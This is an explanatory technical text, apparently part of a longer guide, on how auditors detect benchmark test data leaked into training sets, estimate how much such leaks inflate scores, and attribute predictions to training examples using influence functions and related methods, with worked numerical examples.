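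In *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2020), Björn Barz and Joachim Denzler used feature matching to look for leaks in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two sets of tiny photographs that researchers had been using to compare image classifiers for about a decade. They retrieved the closest training image for each test image and checked the pairs by eye. They found that 3.3% of CIFAR-10's test images and 10% of CIFAR-100's had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. Checking by eye was necessary because images with similar features aren't always duplicates. In the tomato app's data, two photos of one leaf would be close together, but so might photos of two different leaves with the same disease, which aren't a leak.

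### Semantic duplicates in Olmo 3

Spiesberger and colleagues ran the most thorough search by meaning so far, on the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They call training on semantic duplicates of test questions *soft contamination*. They embedded all of the post-training data and a random 1% of the pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes of text, which took two days on eight high-end GPUs. They then compared this data with four benchmarks: MBPP (short Python exercises), CodeForces (competitive programming problems), MuSR (murder mysteries with two suspects) and ZebraLogic (logic puzzles).

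For each MBPP and CodeForces problem, they took candidates from the most similar 0.1% of texts in each of five datasets and had Gemini 3 Flash check up to 100 of them per dataset for semantic duplicates. A stronger model then checked the pairs that Gemini 3 Flash had flagged. Every MBPP problem had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of CodeForces problems. They found none for MuSR. For ZebraLogic, they found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test set in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed this.

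Ordinary filters would have missed most of the semantic duplicates. The researchers ran the confirmed pairs through filters that several developers had published and some standard alternatives. Together, the filters removed 10.87% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.57% of the MBPP pairs.

How alarming this is depends on what counts as a duplicate. Spiesberger and colleagues include any training problem that would teach a model to solve the test problem, even if it is more general or has a different story. In 63.2% of the CodeForces pairs and 42.9% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. One MBPP exercise is to calculate the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a function that does this in another programming language. Any useful collection of code would probably contain such a function. Training on it seems closer to ordinary practice for an exam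 than to seeing the exam in advance, but it does mean that MBPP can't show whether a model can solve unfamiliar problems.

The figure for CodeForces may also be too high. The researchers labelled 190 pairs themselves to check the first judge. It identified at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task, but missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was more general than the test problem. It wrongly flagged up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. They conclude that their results are lower bounds, since the judge missed duplicates more often than it raised false alarms. But they counted problems with *at least one* duplicate, so each extra pair checked for a problem adds another chance of a false alarm. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of unrelated pairs, the chance of at least one false alarm among 100 pairs is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. The second check would have removed some of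 these false alarms. The MBPP figure is more reliable, because the single closest match was a duplicate for about 90% of its problems. That was true of only 28.4% of CodeForces problems, so most of the 75.9% depends on candidates further down the list.

The researchers next tested whether such duplicates raise scores. They split each benchmark in half, wrote or generated duplicates of one half, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on them, and tested it on the original questions from both halves. For comparison, they also fine-tuned it on training texts that were close to the benchmark's questions but weren't duplicates. In the table below, each cell for duplicates gives the accuracy (in %) on the duplicated half, then on the other half. The semantic duplicates are the most heavily altered version for MuSR and simple paraphrases for ZebraLogic.

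| Benchmark | Before | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates | Similar non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66.0 | 87.9 / 87.3 | 87.5 / 87.9 | 65.3 to 68.6 |
| ZebraLogic | 36.9 | 48.4 / 43.4 | 39.2 / 36.2 | 22.9 |
| MBPP | 46.4 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 48.8 |

On MuSR, semantic duplicates helped as much as exact copies, and they helped just as much with mysteries the model had not been trained on in any form, so the model can't simply have been remembering answers. Spiesberger and colleagues call this *shallow generalization*, meaning that the gains extend to the rest of the benchmark but not to related ones. Their evidence that the gains don't extend to related benchmarks is thin. The score on True Detective, another test with mysteries, stayed flat, but Olmo 3 started close to chance (28% against about 24%), so the score might have stayed flat whatever the model had learned.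 The gains on MBPP did carry over to a related benchmark, HumanEval, where accuracy rose from 55.3% to 67.0%.

Some of the improvement also came from the teacher model, Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the worked solutions included in the duplicates and gets 91.6% on MuSR. When the researchers used a weaker model to write the solutions, exact copies raised the score to 82.5% instead of 87.1%. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered the score by more than eight points.

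A second experiment used a more realistic proportion of duplicates. From the MBPP results, the researchers estimated that about 4 in every 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test question. They put four semantic duplicates of each of 125 MuSR mysteries into a set of 10,000 ordinary fine-tuning examples and trained three models on it for ten passes. Compared with models trained on clean data, accuracy on the *other* 125 mysteries was 11.4 points higher for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Qwen3-8B and 11.4 for Qwen3.5-9B. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the model trained on clean data got worse late in training.

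These effects are large, but I would not call this much duplication realistic for MuSR. Duplicates of all 125 mysteries made up 5% of the data, and the search had found none that occurred naturally. The experiment shows what would happen if murder mysteries were as common in training data as beginners' Python exercises.

### The right topic and the wrong document

Similarity is also unreliable for finding the source of an answer. *DataDignity* (Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier, 2026) tests this with FakeWiki, a set of 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist. Because the facts are invented, a model can only have learned them from these articles. The researchers trained nine open models on the articles, asked them questions, and gave each search method the answers to trace.

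FakeWiki also contains decoys, which keep an article's topic, name and much of its wording but remove or alter the facts needed to answer the questions. For example, if an article about an invented lighthouse names its architect, the decoy might describe the same lighthouse in nearly the same words but leave out the architect's name. When a model is asked who designed the lighthouse, a search by topic has little basis for ranking the real source above the decoy.

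The researchers tried eleven standard search methods and counted how often a correct source appeared in the top ten results. With the best method for each model and question type, the average rate was 55.7% for plain questions, 36.7% for questions surrounded by irrelevant text, and 12.0% for indirect questions. The average across all five question types was 37.3%. These figures reflect every kind of failure, so they don't show how many failures were due to decoys.

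Li and colleagues then trained a ranking program on examples that included decoys as wrong answers, which raised the average to 52.2%. The program still missed the source nearly half the time, in a collection far smaller than any real training set. Training it also required examples with known sources, which an auditor of an ordinary model won't have. The researchers recommend using such rankings to find documents for a person to read.

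### Choosing a threshold

Every search needs a threshold, and moving it trades false alarms for misses. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, provide a simple example. They searched the web for 513 MMLU questions and flagged a question only if the results contained more than 30% of its eight-word runs and also the correct answer. This rule flagged 13.8% of the questions. Another 40.7% had some overlap, so a rule that accepted any overlap would have flagged more than half. (They searched web pages, not any model's training data, so neither figure shows what a model had seen.)

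The best threshold depends on how the matches will be used. Suppose a developer has a billion documents, 1,000 of which contain test questions, and a filter that catches 900 of these but wrongly flags one in every 100,000 of the others. It flags about 10,900 documents, of which only 8% are real leaks. Deleting them all would wrongly remove about 0.001% of the data, which hardly matters, but an auditor who published the same list as evidence of cheating would be wrong about most of it.

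By that reasoning, the K2 team could probably have used a threshold lower than 0.85. About 172,000 of its 197,149 matches scored 0.95 or higher, so the team was mostly deleting near-exact copies. A lower threshold would have caught more edited copies but still missed most real paraphrases.

False alarms do more harm when the developer removes questions from the test instead of documents from the training data, because each one throws away a good question. If easy questions are more likely to resemble something on the web, the cleaned test will also be harder than the original, and a drop in the score could be mistaken for the effect of a leak. In *IronLLM*, Yang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) removed test questions for a small model designed for robots, after searching its training data with both n-grams and embeddings.

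Setting a threshold is particularly hard for embedding searches. In the Olmo 3 study, almost no pairs with a cosine similarity below 0.35 were duplicates, and the share of duplicates rose steeply between 0.4 and 0.7. Even above 0.8, only 60–85% were duplicates. A cutoff of 0.8 would therefore produce many false alarms and still miss many real duplicates. The auditor can estimate both kinds of error by reading random samples of pairs from just above and just below the threshold.

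## Measuring how much leaked data raised a score

A leak doesn't always raise a score, because the model might have answered the leaked questions correctly anyway.

*Inflation* is a model's observed score minus its *counterfactual score*, the score it would have had if the leaked items had been absent from training. Retraining a large model without those items usually costs too much, so auditors estimate the counterfactual score from other questions, other models or smaller experiments.

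### Comparing leaked and clean items

The easiest way to estimate the effect of leaked data is to compare a model's accuracy on leaked and clean test items. For example, in *HRM-Text* (2026), a report on two small language models, the developers searched the training data for runs of 13 and 20 tokens from each test question. The larger model may have benefited slightly from leaked questions in DROP, a reading test, but it still scored 81.1 on the 5,904 questions with no overlap.

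This is reassuring about DROP, but the method can mislead when leaked questions are easier or harder than the others. Suppose 20% of a benchmark's questions leaked, and the audited model gets 90% of the leaked questions and 60% of the clean ones right, for an overall score of 66%. If the leak caused the whole 30-point gap, the model would have scored 60% without it, so the leak raised the score by 6 points.

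The auditor tests a reference model that never saw the leaked questions to find out whether they are easier. It gets 70% of the leaked questions and 55% of the clean ones. A leak can't explain this 15-point gap, so the leaked questions are probably easier. If they are easier for the audited model by the same amount, it would have got 75% of them without the leak, instead of the 90% it did get. In that case, the leak added 15 points on a fifth of the test, or about 3 points overall.

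In general, if *p* is the share of questions that leaked, *A* is the audited model's accuracy and *R* is the reference model's:

inflation ≈ *p* × [(*A*_leaked − *A*_clean) − (*R*_leaked − *R*_clean)]

The simpler comparisons both overestimate the inflation in this example:

| Comparison | Estimated inflation |
|---|---|
| Leaked and clean questions, audited model only | 0.2 × 30 = 6 points |
| Audited and reference models, whole test | 66 − 58 = 8 points |
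| Both together | 0.2 × (30 − 15) = 3 points |

The second comparison gives too high an estimate because the audited model also scores 5 points higher on the clean questions, where the leak gave it no direct help. Even the best estimate has a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 5 points from sampling error alone, with 1,000 questions.

The formula assumes that, without the leak, the audited model would have had the same gap between the two groups as the reference model. This can't hold if the audited model answered 90% of the clean questions correctly, because its expected score on the leaked ones would then be 105%. It can also fail if the leaked questions are all about medicine and the audited model happens to be better at medicine than the reference model. The reference model might also have been trained on some of the leaked questions, which would usually make the estimate too low.

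The formula fails most seriously when a leak also raises scores on the clean questions, as it did in the MuSR experiment in the previous section. *When Benchmarks Leak* (Chai, Yu and Sakuma, 2026) fine-tuned a Mistral model on a mixture that included three copies of some TruthfulQA questions. The model got 97.6% of those questions right, and 86.1% of other, unseen TruthfulQA questions. A model fine-tuned without any of the benchmark got 28.7% and 26.9%. The leak therefore added about 69 points on the leaked questions, but the formula would give 10, because it counts the gain on unseen questions as real ability.

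### Writing a fresh test

An auditor who doesn't know which questions leaked can write new ones of the same kind and see whether the model does worse on them. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this for GSM8K, a popular set of school maths problems. The new set, GSM1k, has 1,000 problems that match GSM8K's in human solve rate, number of steps and size of answer.

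Some models did much worse on the new problems. Xwin-Math-7B dropped from 52.9% to 42.8%, while Llama-2-70b dropped from 53.8% to 51.6%. *Excess Separability* (2026), which re-examines this evidence, reports that the leading companies' models showed little or no gap. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K problems tended to have larger gaps, but that likelihood accounted for only about a third of the variation in how the models ranked by gap (*r*² = 0.36).

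*Excess Separability* points out that a gap could also mean that GSM1k is harder in some way its makers didn't match, or that models had overfitted to GSM8K's style. It proposes checking the match by testing whether the two sets can be told apart by superficial features alone. If they can't, this rules out differences in those features, but GSM1k could still be harder in some other way.

If a clean reference model, one that had never seen GSM8K, also scored 4 points lower on GSM1k, the auditor could subtract those 4 points from the other models' gaps. A model that solves nearly every problem in both sets can't have a large gap, so the absence of a gap in the strongest models is weaker evidence than it seems. A new test also becomes less reliable once its questions are posted online, because later models may train on them.

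### Planting test items

Researchers can also create a leak deliberately and train a second model without it. For example, *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) compares two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one fine-tuned on 15,000 clean examples and the other on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies of each of six benchmarks. The model trained on the benchmarks scored 10.8 points higher on average. It scored 40.0% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 21.7% for the clean model, but both scored 77.5% on another competition, AMC 2023. These are small tests, so chance may explain some of the difference.

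*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) reports a more careful experiment, in which each question served as its own control. Singh generated 2,048 small programming tasks, half in the database language SQL and half in Python. Each task depends on one missing value, such as the cutoff in "keep records with a score of at least ___". The model sees four possible values and a made-up code. A private list links each code to the right value. Nothing in the task shows which value is right, so a model that hasn't seen the list can only guess.

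For each model and language, Singh trained two *adapters*, small sets of extra weights added to a model. One learned the answers to half the tasks, and the other learned the answers to the rest. Singh then compared the two adapters' accuracy on each task. Each task was leaked for one adapter and clean for the other, so the leaked tasks could not be easier than the clean ones.

| Model and language | Without the answer in training | With the answer in training | Effect (points) |
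|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SQL | 24.8% | 28.1% | +3.2 |
| Mistral 7B, Python | 24.7% | 31.9% | +7.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, SQL | 25.0% | 35.7% | +10.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B, Python | 25.0% | 29.2% | +4.3 |

All four effects are statistically significant, so the leak clearly caused the gains. The gains are surprisingly small, given that each adapter saw each of its answers 64 times (32 times in each of two formats). Assuming a model either knew an answer or guessed, it knew only about 4% to 14% of the answers it had trained on. The size of the gains depends on Singh's settings, including how strongly the adapters were applied, so an auditor shouldn't subtract 3 to 11 points from another model's score. Singh notes that the experiment measures the effect of a controlled leak late in training, with one adapter for each half of the tasks, and doesn't estimate the average effect of leaks from the web.

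The effect persisted when Singh reworded the tasks (3.2 to 10.3 points) and when Singh renamed the tables and fields (2.8 to 5.6 points). These tests are limited because the code that identifies the answer stayed the same, so a model could look up that code and ignore everything else.

### Correcting a score with known leaks

A developer can also use planted items to correct for leaks that happened by accident. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*, propose that developers deliberately add some test items to the training data, in known numbers of copies, and keep others out. After training, the correction works like this:

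1. The developer measures how probable the model finds the text of each planted and each held-out item. Models usually give higher probabilities to text they have memorised.
2. The developer fits a curve that converts this measurement into *m*, the probability that an item leaked, and applies it to the rest of the test.
3. A second language model's confidence in the right answer helps to estimate *c*, the probability that the audited model would have answered correctly without a leak.
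4. Each item then counts as *m* × *c* + (1 − *m*) × *y*, where *y* is 1 if the model answered correctly and 0 if it didn't.

Suppose the model answers a question correctly, the chance that the question leaked is 80%, and without the leak the model would have had a 50% chance of getting it right. The question then counts as 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 of a correct answer. A simpler version skips the third step and gives each question less weight the more likely it is to have leaked.

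To see how well this works, Wei and colleagues used the Hubble models, which come in pairs. Both models in a pair train on the same text, but one also gets test items, in up to 256 copies each. The other model supplies the counterfactual score. The researchers simulated 500-question tests from MMLU in which 30% of the questions had leaked. The table gives the typical error in points, measured as the root mean square:

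| Which questions leaked | No correction | Less weight for likely leaks | Full correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 1 copy | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| Random, 16 copies | 6.4 | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Random, 64 or 256 copies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 1.8 |
| Easy ones, 64 or 256 copies | 0.5 | 7.5 | 11.2 |
| Hard ones, 64 or 256 copies | 29.2 | 22.3 | 15.4 |

The correction works very well when a random selection of questions leaked many times. When the leaked questions were easy, it makes the score much less accurate, because the model would have answered them correctly anyway and the uncorrected score was nearly right. When the leaked questions were hard, it removes only about half of the error. A developer therefore needs some idea of which questions leaked before trusting the corrected score.

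Spiking requires only about ten planted items to fit the curve, although estimating *c* takes several hundred clean ones. The planted items don't have to be benchmark questions. On heavily leaked MMLU questions, the simpler correction had an error of 5.5 points with a curve fitted to planted Wikipedia passages, compared with 4.7 with one fitted to MMLU itself. But Wei and colleagues tested only exact copies, and they chose not to correct for any gains that spread to clean questions, which they regard as part of generalisation. Developers also can't spike a model that has already been trained.

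### Duplicates that barely moved the score

*Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (Vangala, Guda and colleagues, 2026) audited public collections of brain scans used to test tumour classifiers. In the most widely used collection, 460 of the 1,600 test images (28.8%) had a near-duplicate in the training set. The researchers found these by comparing pixels, after a standard perceptual hash wrongly flagged 93% of the test images in a clean set of chest X-rays.

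They trained nine kinds of image network, three times each, and scored them with and without the 460 images. If the duplicates had inflated the scores, removing them should have lowered accuracy. Instead, it rose by 0.9 points on average, and the best network, ConvNeXt-T, scored 95.0% both times. (These figures are for balanced accuracy, which gives each diagnosis equal weight.)

The researchers also estimated which parts of each image had influenced the network. They expected a network that had memorised a scan to rely less on anatomy. About 29% of the influence came from outside the brain for leaked images, compared with 28% for clean ones. They concluded that memorisation wasn't driving performance.

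That may be right, but both checks have weaknesses. The first compares leaked and clean images without allowing for differences in difficulty. The weakest network improved by 3.3 points when the leaked images were removed, which suggests that those images were harder. If so, a better network might have memorised them and still scored about the same on both groups. The second check might miss memorisation because a network could memorise a scan by the shape of the brain itself.

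Vangala and colleagues tried to settle this with two reference models that had not trained on any of the collections. BiomedCLIP scored higher on the leaked images than on the others (89.1% against 85.6%), suggesting they were easier, while CLIP scored much lower on them (86.5% against 96.6%), suggesting they were harder. For a network that did equally well on both groups, the formula above would give an inflation of about −1 point with BiomedCLIP and +3 points with CLIP. The researchers reported the contradiction and used neither result.

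ConvNeXt-T also had little to gain from the leak, since it was already getting 95% of the other images right. If the leaked images were as hard as the others, recalling all 460 perfectly would have raised its score by only about 1.4 points. The researchers could have measured the effect directly by removing the training copies and retraining, which is practical for networks this small.

The benchmark still has problems despite the stable score. The researchers could trace 201 test images to individual patients, and 192 of them came from patients who also had scans in the training set, so many of the "clean" images were probably not independent either. The scans without tumours also came from a different source, which removing duplicates doesn't fix. A simple program that used only file properties, such as image dimensions and file size, detected tumours with 95.9% balanced accuracy, compared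 with 98.9% for the best network.

### Why the effects vary

These results differ partly because some models had more room to improve. In Singh's experiment, a model without the leaked answers scored 25%, so almost anything a model learned from those answers could raise its score. The brain-scan networks could get most answers right without recognising an image, which left less room for leakage to raise their scores.

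Scores also rise with the number of leaked copies, but not in proportion to it. In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text with 0 to 3,162 copies of the test set of MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Scores stayed close to those of a clean model with up to 10 copies, then jumped at about 100. But after training on a single copy, most of the models already assigned much higher probability to the test solutions, so a leak can leave clear traces in a model even when there are too few copies to raise its score noticeably.

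These models had only 34 to 344 million parameters, and the larger ones gained more from the same number of copies. An auditor therefore can't assume that ten copies are harmless in a model a thousand times larger. The 7-billion-parameter Mistral model in Chai and colleagues' study gained 44 points on leaked MMLU questions after only three copies.

That model was also fine-tuned on the questions at the end of its training, so little further training followed that could weaken their effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues kept training heavily contaminated models on fresh text, the test solutions became less probable. Fine-tuning on MATH's practice problems had the same effect on models that had been trained on the test more than 10 times, though it helped models with fewer exposures. A leak early in a long training run may therefore matter less than the same leak near the end.

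The evidence on reworded questions conflicts. Schaeffer and colleagues' models scored almost zero when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, no matter how many copies of the original problems the models had trained on. But the contaminated Mistral model did nearly as well on paraphrased MMLU questions (87.5%) as on the originals (89.2%). This is probably because the small models could only recite long solutions word for word, while a capable model can recognise a familiar question and needs to recall only a short answer.

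Test settings can also change how much a leak inflates a score. *Temperature* controls how much randomness a model uses when it picks each word of an answer. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from correctly reciting the rest of a solution. The drop was larger for longer solutions. Two testers using different temperatures could therefore get very different estimates of inflation for the same model and leak.

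### What to do with an affected score

The simplest option is to withdraw the score, as the Soofi S team did with GPQA. This makes sense when other tests cover the same ability and nobody can estimate how much the leak raised the score.

If the developer knows which questions leaked, it can recompute the score on the rest. The new score isn't comparable with published scores on the full test, so the developer also has to recompute its competitors' scores on the same questions. In the worked example, the audited model gets 60% on the clean questions, which is below its counterfactual score of 63% because those questions are harder. But its 5-point lead over the reference model is the same as it would be on the full test without the leak. Recomputing therefore gives a fair comparison if none of the remaining questions leaked and the leak didn't help the model answer them.

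A third option is to correct the model's behaviour during the test. Chai and colleagues do this by slightly altering the vectors that represent each question inside the model. They train a small network to choose alterations that make the contaminated model's answers resemble those of a reference model, which is usually the version from before the suspect fine-tuning. This method requires access to the model's weights.

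The method worked better on Mistral than on LLaMA-3. On leaked MMLU questions, it lowered Mistral's accuracy from 89.2% to 45.8%, within a point of the clean model's 45.1%. It lowered LLaMA-3's from 92.1% to 74.1%, still well above the clean model's 57.6%. An auditor without a clean model for comparison could not tell which result they had. Pulling a model towards an earlier version could also remove real improvements from fine-tuning. The experiments provide little evidence on this, because the clean fine-tuning wasn't aimed at the benchmarks. Rewording the questions, which needs no access to the weights, lowered LLaMA-3's accuracy only to 88.6%.

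A corrected average that looks right can hide large errors. In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) re-examined LNE-blocking, a correction method that some of them had published a year earlier. On a version of Llama-2 contaminated with half of GSM8K's test questions, LNE-blocking reduced the gap between the contaminated and clean models' average scores from 32 points to about 2. But it made the model too weak on some questions and left it too strong on others, and these errors mostly cancelled out in the average. The model's chance of solving a typical question was still off by 19 points, compared with 38 without the correction. There is no reason to expect the errors to cancel with another model. When the leaked questions were paraphrases, LNE-blocking did worse than no correction on all three models, by Hou and colleagues' preferred measure.

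The last option is to publish the score with a warning. Cursor, which makes AI coding tools, instead left an affected score out of its announcement of Grok 4.5, a model it trained jointly with SpaceXAI and released in July 2026. In a note to *Introducing Grok 4.5*, Cursor disclosed that it had accidentally included an earlier snapshot of its own codebase in the training data. This gave the model an advantage on CursorBench, Cursor's test of coding tasks from real sessions with its product. The company said the "exact impact is unclear" and removed the data for future models.

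Cursor did include the score on its public leaderboard, with an asterisk and the same explanation. Grok 4.5's best setting scored 66.7%, which placed it seventh, level with one setting of Claude Opus 5. The warning is honest, but readers can't tell from it how far to discount the score. If the leak had added 5 points to each of Grok 4.5's scores, subtracting them would move its best setting from seventh to sixteenth.

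Cursor could have given readers a rough range for how much the leak raised the score by comparing results on tasks that involve code in the snapshot with results on tasks that involve newer code, using the other models on the leaderboard as references. Instead, it replaced the tasks, and by November 2026 it had moved to CursorBench 4.0, which lists Grok 4.6 and 4.7 but not Grok 4.5.

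## Estimating which training examples drove a prediction

Sometimes an auditor needs to explain a single prediction. Suppose the tomato app labels a customer's healthy leaf "blight", and the firm wants to know which training photos led to the mistake. Finding training photos that look similar to the leaf would not be enough to answer this.

The direct way to find out is *leave-one-out retraining*. The firm removes one photo, retrains the app in the same way, and records how much the output for the customer's leaf changes. That change is the photo's influence. The firm then puts the photo back and repeats the process with the next one.

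Measuring the effect of each of *n* training examples by removing it and retraining takes *n* + 1 training runs. One of the language models discussed below trained on about 11.4 million pieces of text, and training it even twice is expensive. Two runs on identical data also usually produce slightly different models, because programs usually start from random weights and shuffle the examples. To average out this randomness, *LoRIF* (2026) used 50 random seeds to measure the effects of removing 50 examples, one at a time, from a set of only 1,024 short texts. That took 50 × (1 + 50) = 2,550 training runs.

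### The influence-function formula

*Influence functions* estimate the effect of removing a training example without retraining the model. They use calculus to work out what would happen if the example counted slightly more or less in training. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted them to modern machine learning.

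The derivation uses two quantities. The *gradient* of an example's loss (its error) is how fast the loss rises as each weight increases. The *Hessian*, *H*, is a table of how the average gradient changes as the weights change.

1. Training ends at the weights with the lowest average loss. The examples' gradients average to zero there, because their pulls on the weights balance.
2. Now give one example, *z*, a little extra importance ε. The total pull is no longer zero. It is ε*g*_z, where *g*_z is the gradient of *z*.
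3. The weights shift until the pulls balance again. A small shift Δθ changes the average gradient by *H*Δθ, so the new balance requires *H*Δθ + ε*g*_z = 0. This gives Δθ = −ε*H*⁻¹*g*_z.
4. Each example has a 1/*n* share of the average, so removing *z* means setting ε to −1/*n*. The shift is then about *H*⁻¹*g*_z / *n*.
5. To convert the shift in the weights into a change in the output, multiply it by *g*_test, the gradient of the output that the auditor wants to explain.

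The result is:

change in output if *z* is removed ≈ (1/*n*) × *g*_test · *H*⁻¹*g*_z

An auditor should check the sign convention before interpreting a list of influence scores. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) gives a positive score to examples whose removal would make the model less confident in its prediction, whereas Koh and Liang give one to examples that increased the test loss.

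To see how well the formula works, suppose a very small model predicts a tomato seedling's height in centimetres by multiplying its age in weeks by a single weight, θ. It trains on four seedlings, with half the squared error as the loss. The best weight is Σ*xy* / Σ*x*² = 60/30 = 2, so the model predicts that a five-week-old seedling will be 10 cm tall.

Here *H* is the average of *x*², which is 7.5, and *g*_test is 5. The four-week-old seedling is 7 cm tall and the model predicts 8 cm, so its gradient is 4. The estimated effect of removing this seedling is a rise of ¼ × 5 × 4/7.5 = 0.67 cm in the five-week prediction. Retraining on the other three seedlings gives θ = 32/14, or about 2.29, so the prediction actually rises by 1.43 cm.

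| Seedling removed | Estimated change (cm) | Exact change (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week, 3 cm | −0.17 | −0.17 |
| 2 weeks, 4 cm | 0 | 0 |
| 3 weeks, 7 cm | −0.50 | −0.71 |
| 4 weeks, 7 cm | +0.67 | +1.43 |

The formula ranks the seedlings in the right order but gives less than half the true effect of removing the oldest one. It assumes a small change, but removing one seedling removes a quarter of the data. With 100 copies of each seedling in the training set, removing one copy of the four-week-old seedling would change the prediction by 0.00670 cm, and the formula gives 0.00667 cm.

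The two-week-old seedling has no influence because the model already predicts its height exactly, so its gradient is zero. Larger errors produce larger gradients. The Hessian accounts for how strongly the other examples constrain the weights in each direction, so an example has more influence if it moves the weights in a direction that the rest of the data barely constrains. Koh and Liang showed the Hessian's importance using a model that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left out the Hessian, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a particular 7. When they included it, they found that many of those images made the model worse at recognising that 7.

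For a model with 1.38 billion weights, the Hessian would have about 1.9 × 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoided building it by using an iterative method to calculate *H*⁻¹*g*_test once for each query, then multiplying the result by each training gradient. On a simple classifier trained on 55,000 images of digits, their estimates closely matched exact retraining for the 500 images with the largest estimated influence. They also tested a small neural network, but continued training from the existing weights instead of starting again, which is an easier test because the method relies on the weights staying close to where they were.

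### Making the estimate cheaper

Later methods differ mostly in how they handle the Hessian. TracIn, from 2020, drops it. As Barez and colleagues explain, one training step on an example changes the test loss by about −η *g*_test · *g*_z, where η is the step size. TracIn adds up these products over several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. It doesn't assume that training reached a minimum, but the auditor needs the checkpoints, and the sum leaves out the training between them.

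EK-FAC approximates the Hessian separately for each layer. It replaces each layer's part of the Hessian with the product of two smaller matrices, one based on the layer's inputs and the other on the gradients flowing back into it. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, it stores 2 million numbers instead of a trillion. It then corrects the scale of the approximation in each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) used EK-FAC to apply influence functions to large language models.

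LoGRA reduces the computation needed by compressing the gradients, so that a program can store one for every training example. TRAK also compresses gradients, using random projections. It approximates the network as a linear model near its trained weights and averages its estimates over a few separately trained networks.

*Datamodels*, by contrast, estimates influence by retraining. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data, record each model's output for the query, and fit a linear regression that predicts this output from which examples were in each subset. Each example's coefficient is its estimated influence. This takes fewer training runs than leaving out every example in turn, but still far too many for a large language model.

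AirRep is an embedding model for identifying influential text. Its developers fine-tuned models on small subsets of data, measured the effects, and trained AirRep so that its similarity scores would predict them. Scoring new examples then only requires comparing vectors, as in semantic search. The released version does not use the model under audit, so it would give the same scores for any model.

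### Simulating subsets with STRIDE

Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues (2026), in *STRIDE*, combine the subset idea from datamodels with a trick similar to pooled blood testing. A laboratory that expects only a few infected samples can mix each sample into several pools, test the pools, and work out which samples must be infected. STRIDE does this with training examples:

1. It assigns each example to 10 of 1,000 overlapping subsets.
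2. For each subset, it trains a *steering operator*, a small add-on that adjusts the output of the model using its internal activations. The model's own weights don't change. The operator has to improve predictions on the subset's examples while leaving other predictions alone, and the training also encourages the effects of different subsets to add up.
3. For each query, it applies every operator in turn and records how much the model's loss changes, which gives 1,000 measurements.
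4. It then looks for influence scores that add up to these measurements, with a strong preference for solutions in which most scores are zero.

Suppose there are four subsets and six documents, with each document in a different pair of subsets. If the operators for subsets 1 and 3 each lower the loss by 5 and the other two have no effect, the simplest explanation is that the document in both 1 and 3 has an influence of 5.

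This works only if few training examples influence a prediction. Recovering about 50 influential examples from 11.4 million takes on the order of 600 subsets, so 1,000 may be enough. For queries to the pretrained models, STRIDE typically gave non-zero scores to about 55 examples. Its last step favours solutions with few non-zero scores, so this result isn't independent evidence that influence is so concentrated. On a model fine-tuned on 100,000 instruction examples, STRIDE typically gave non-zero scores to 32,873, which is far too many for the mathematical guarantee to apply.

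Dagli and colleagues describe the operators as mimicking models retrained on each subset, but the operators are trained without using any retrained models. Their simulated effects need to be tested against the effects of actual retraining.

### The linear datamodeling score

The usual test is the *linear datamodeling score* (LDS), which *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) sets out step by step:

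1. Draw *M* random subsets of the training data, often containing half the examples each.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the query.
3. Predict each of these outputs by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in the subset.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then average it over many queries.

The LDS for a query is the rank correlation, across subsets *S*_j, between *f*(*S*_j), the output after training on *S*_j, and the sum of the scores τ_i of the examples *i* in *S*_j. An LDS of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the real one.

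The seedling model has six possible subsets of two seedlings. Each seedling's score is its estimate from the earlier table with the sign reversed, because the score now measures the effect of including the seedling.

| Seedlings in training (weeks old) | Sum of scores | Actual five-week prediction (cm) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | −0.67 | 9.00 |
| 1 and 4 | −0.50 | 9.12 |
| 3 and 4 | −0.17 | 9.80 |
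| 1 and 2 | +0.17 | 11.00 |
| 2 and 3 | +0.50 | 11.15 |
| 1 and 3 | +0.67 | 12.00 |

Both columns are in the same order, so the LDS is 1, even though the formula's estimate for removing the oldest seedling was less than half the true effect. A high LDS therefore doesn't show that a method estimates the size of an effect accurately.

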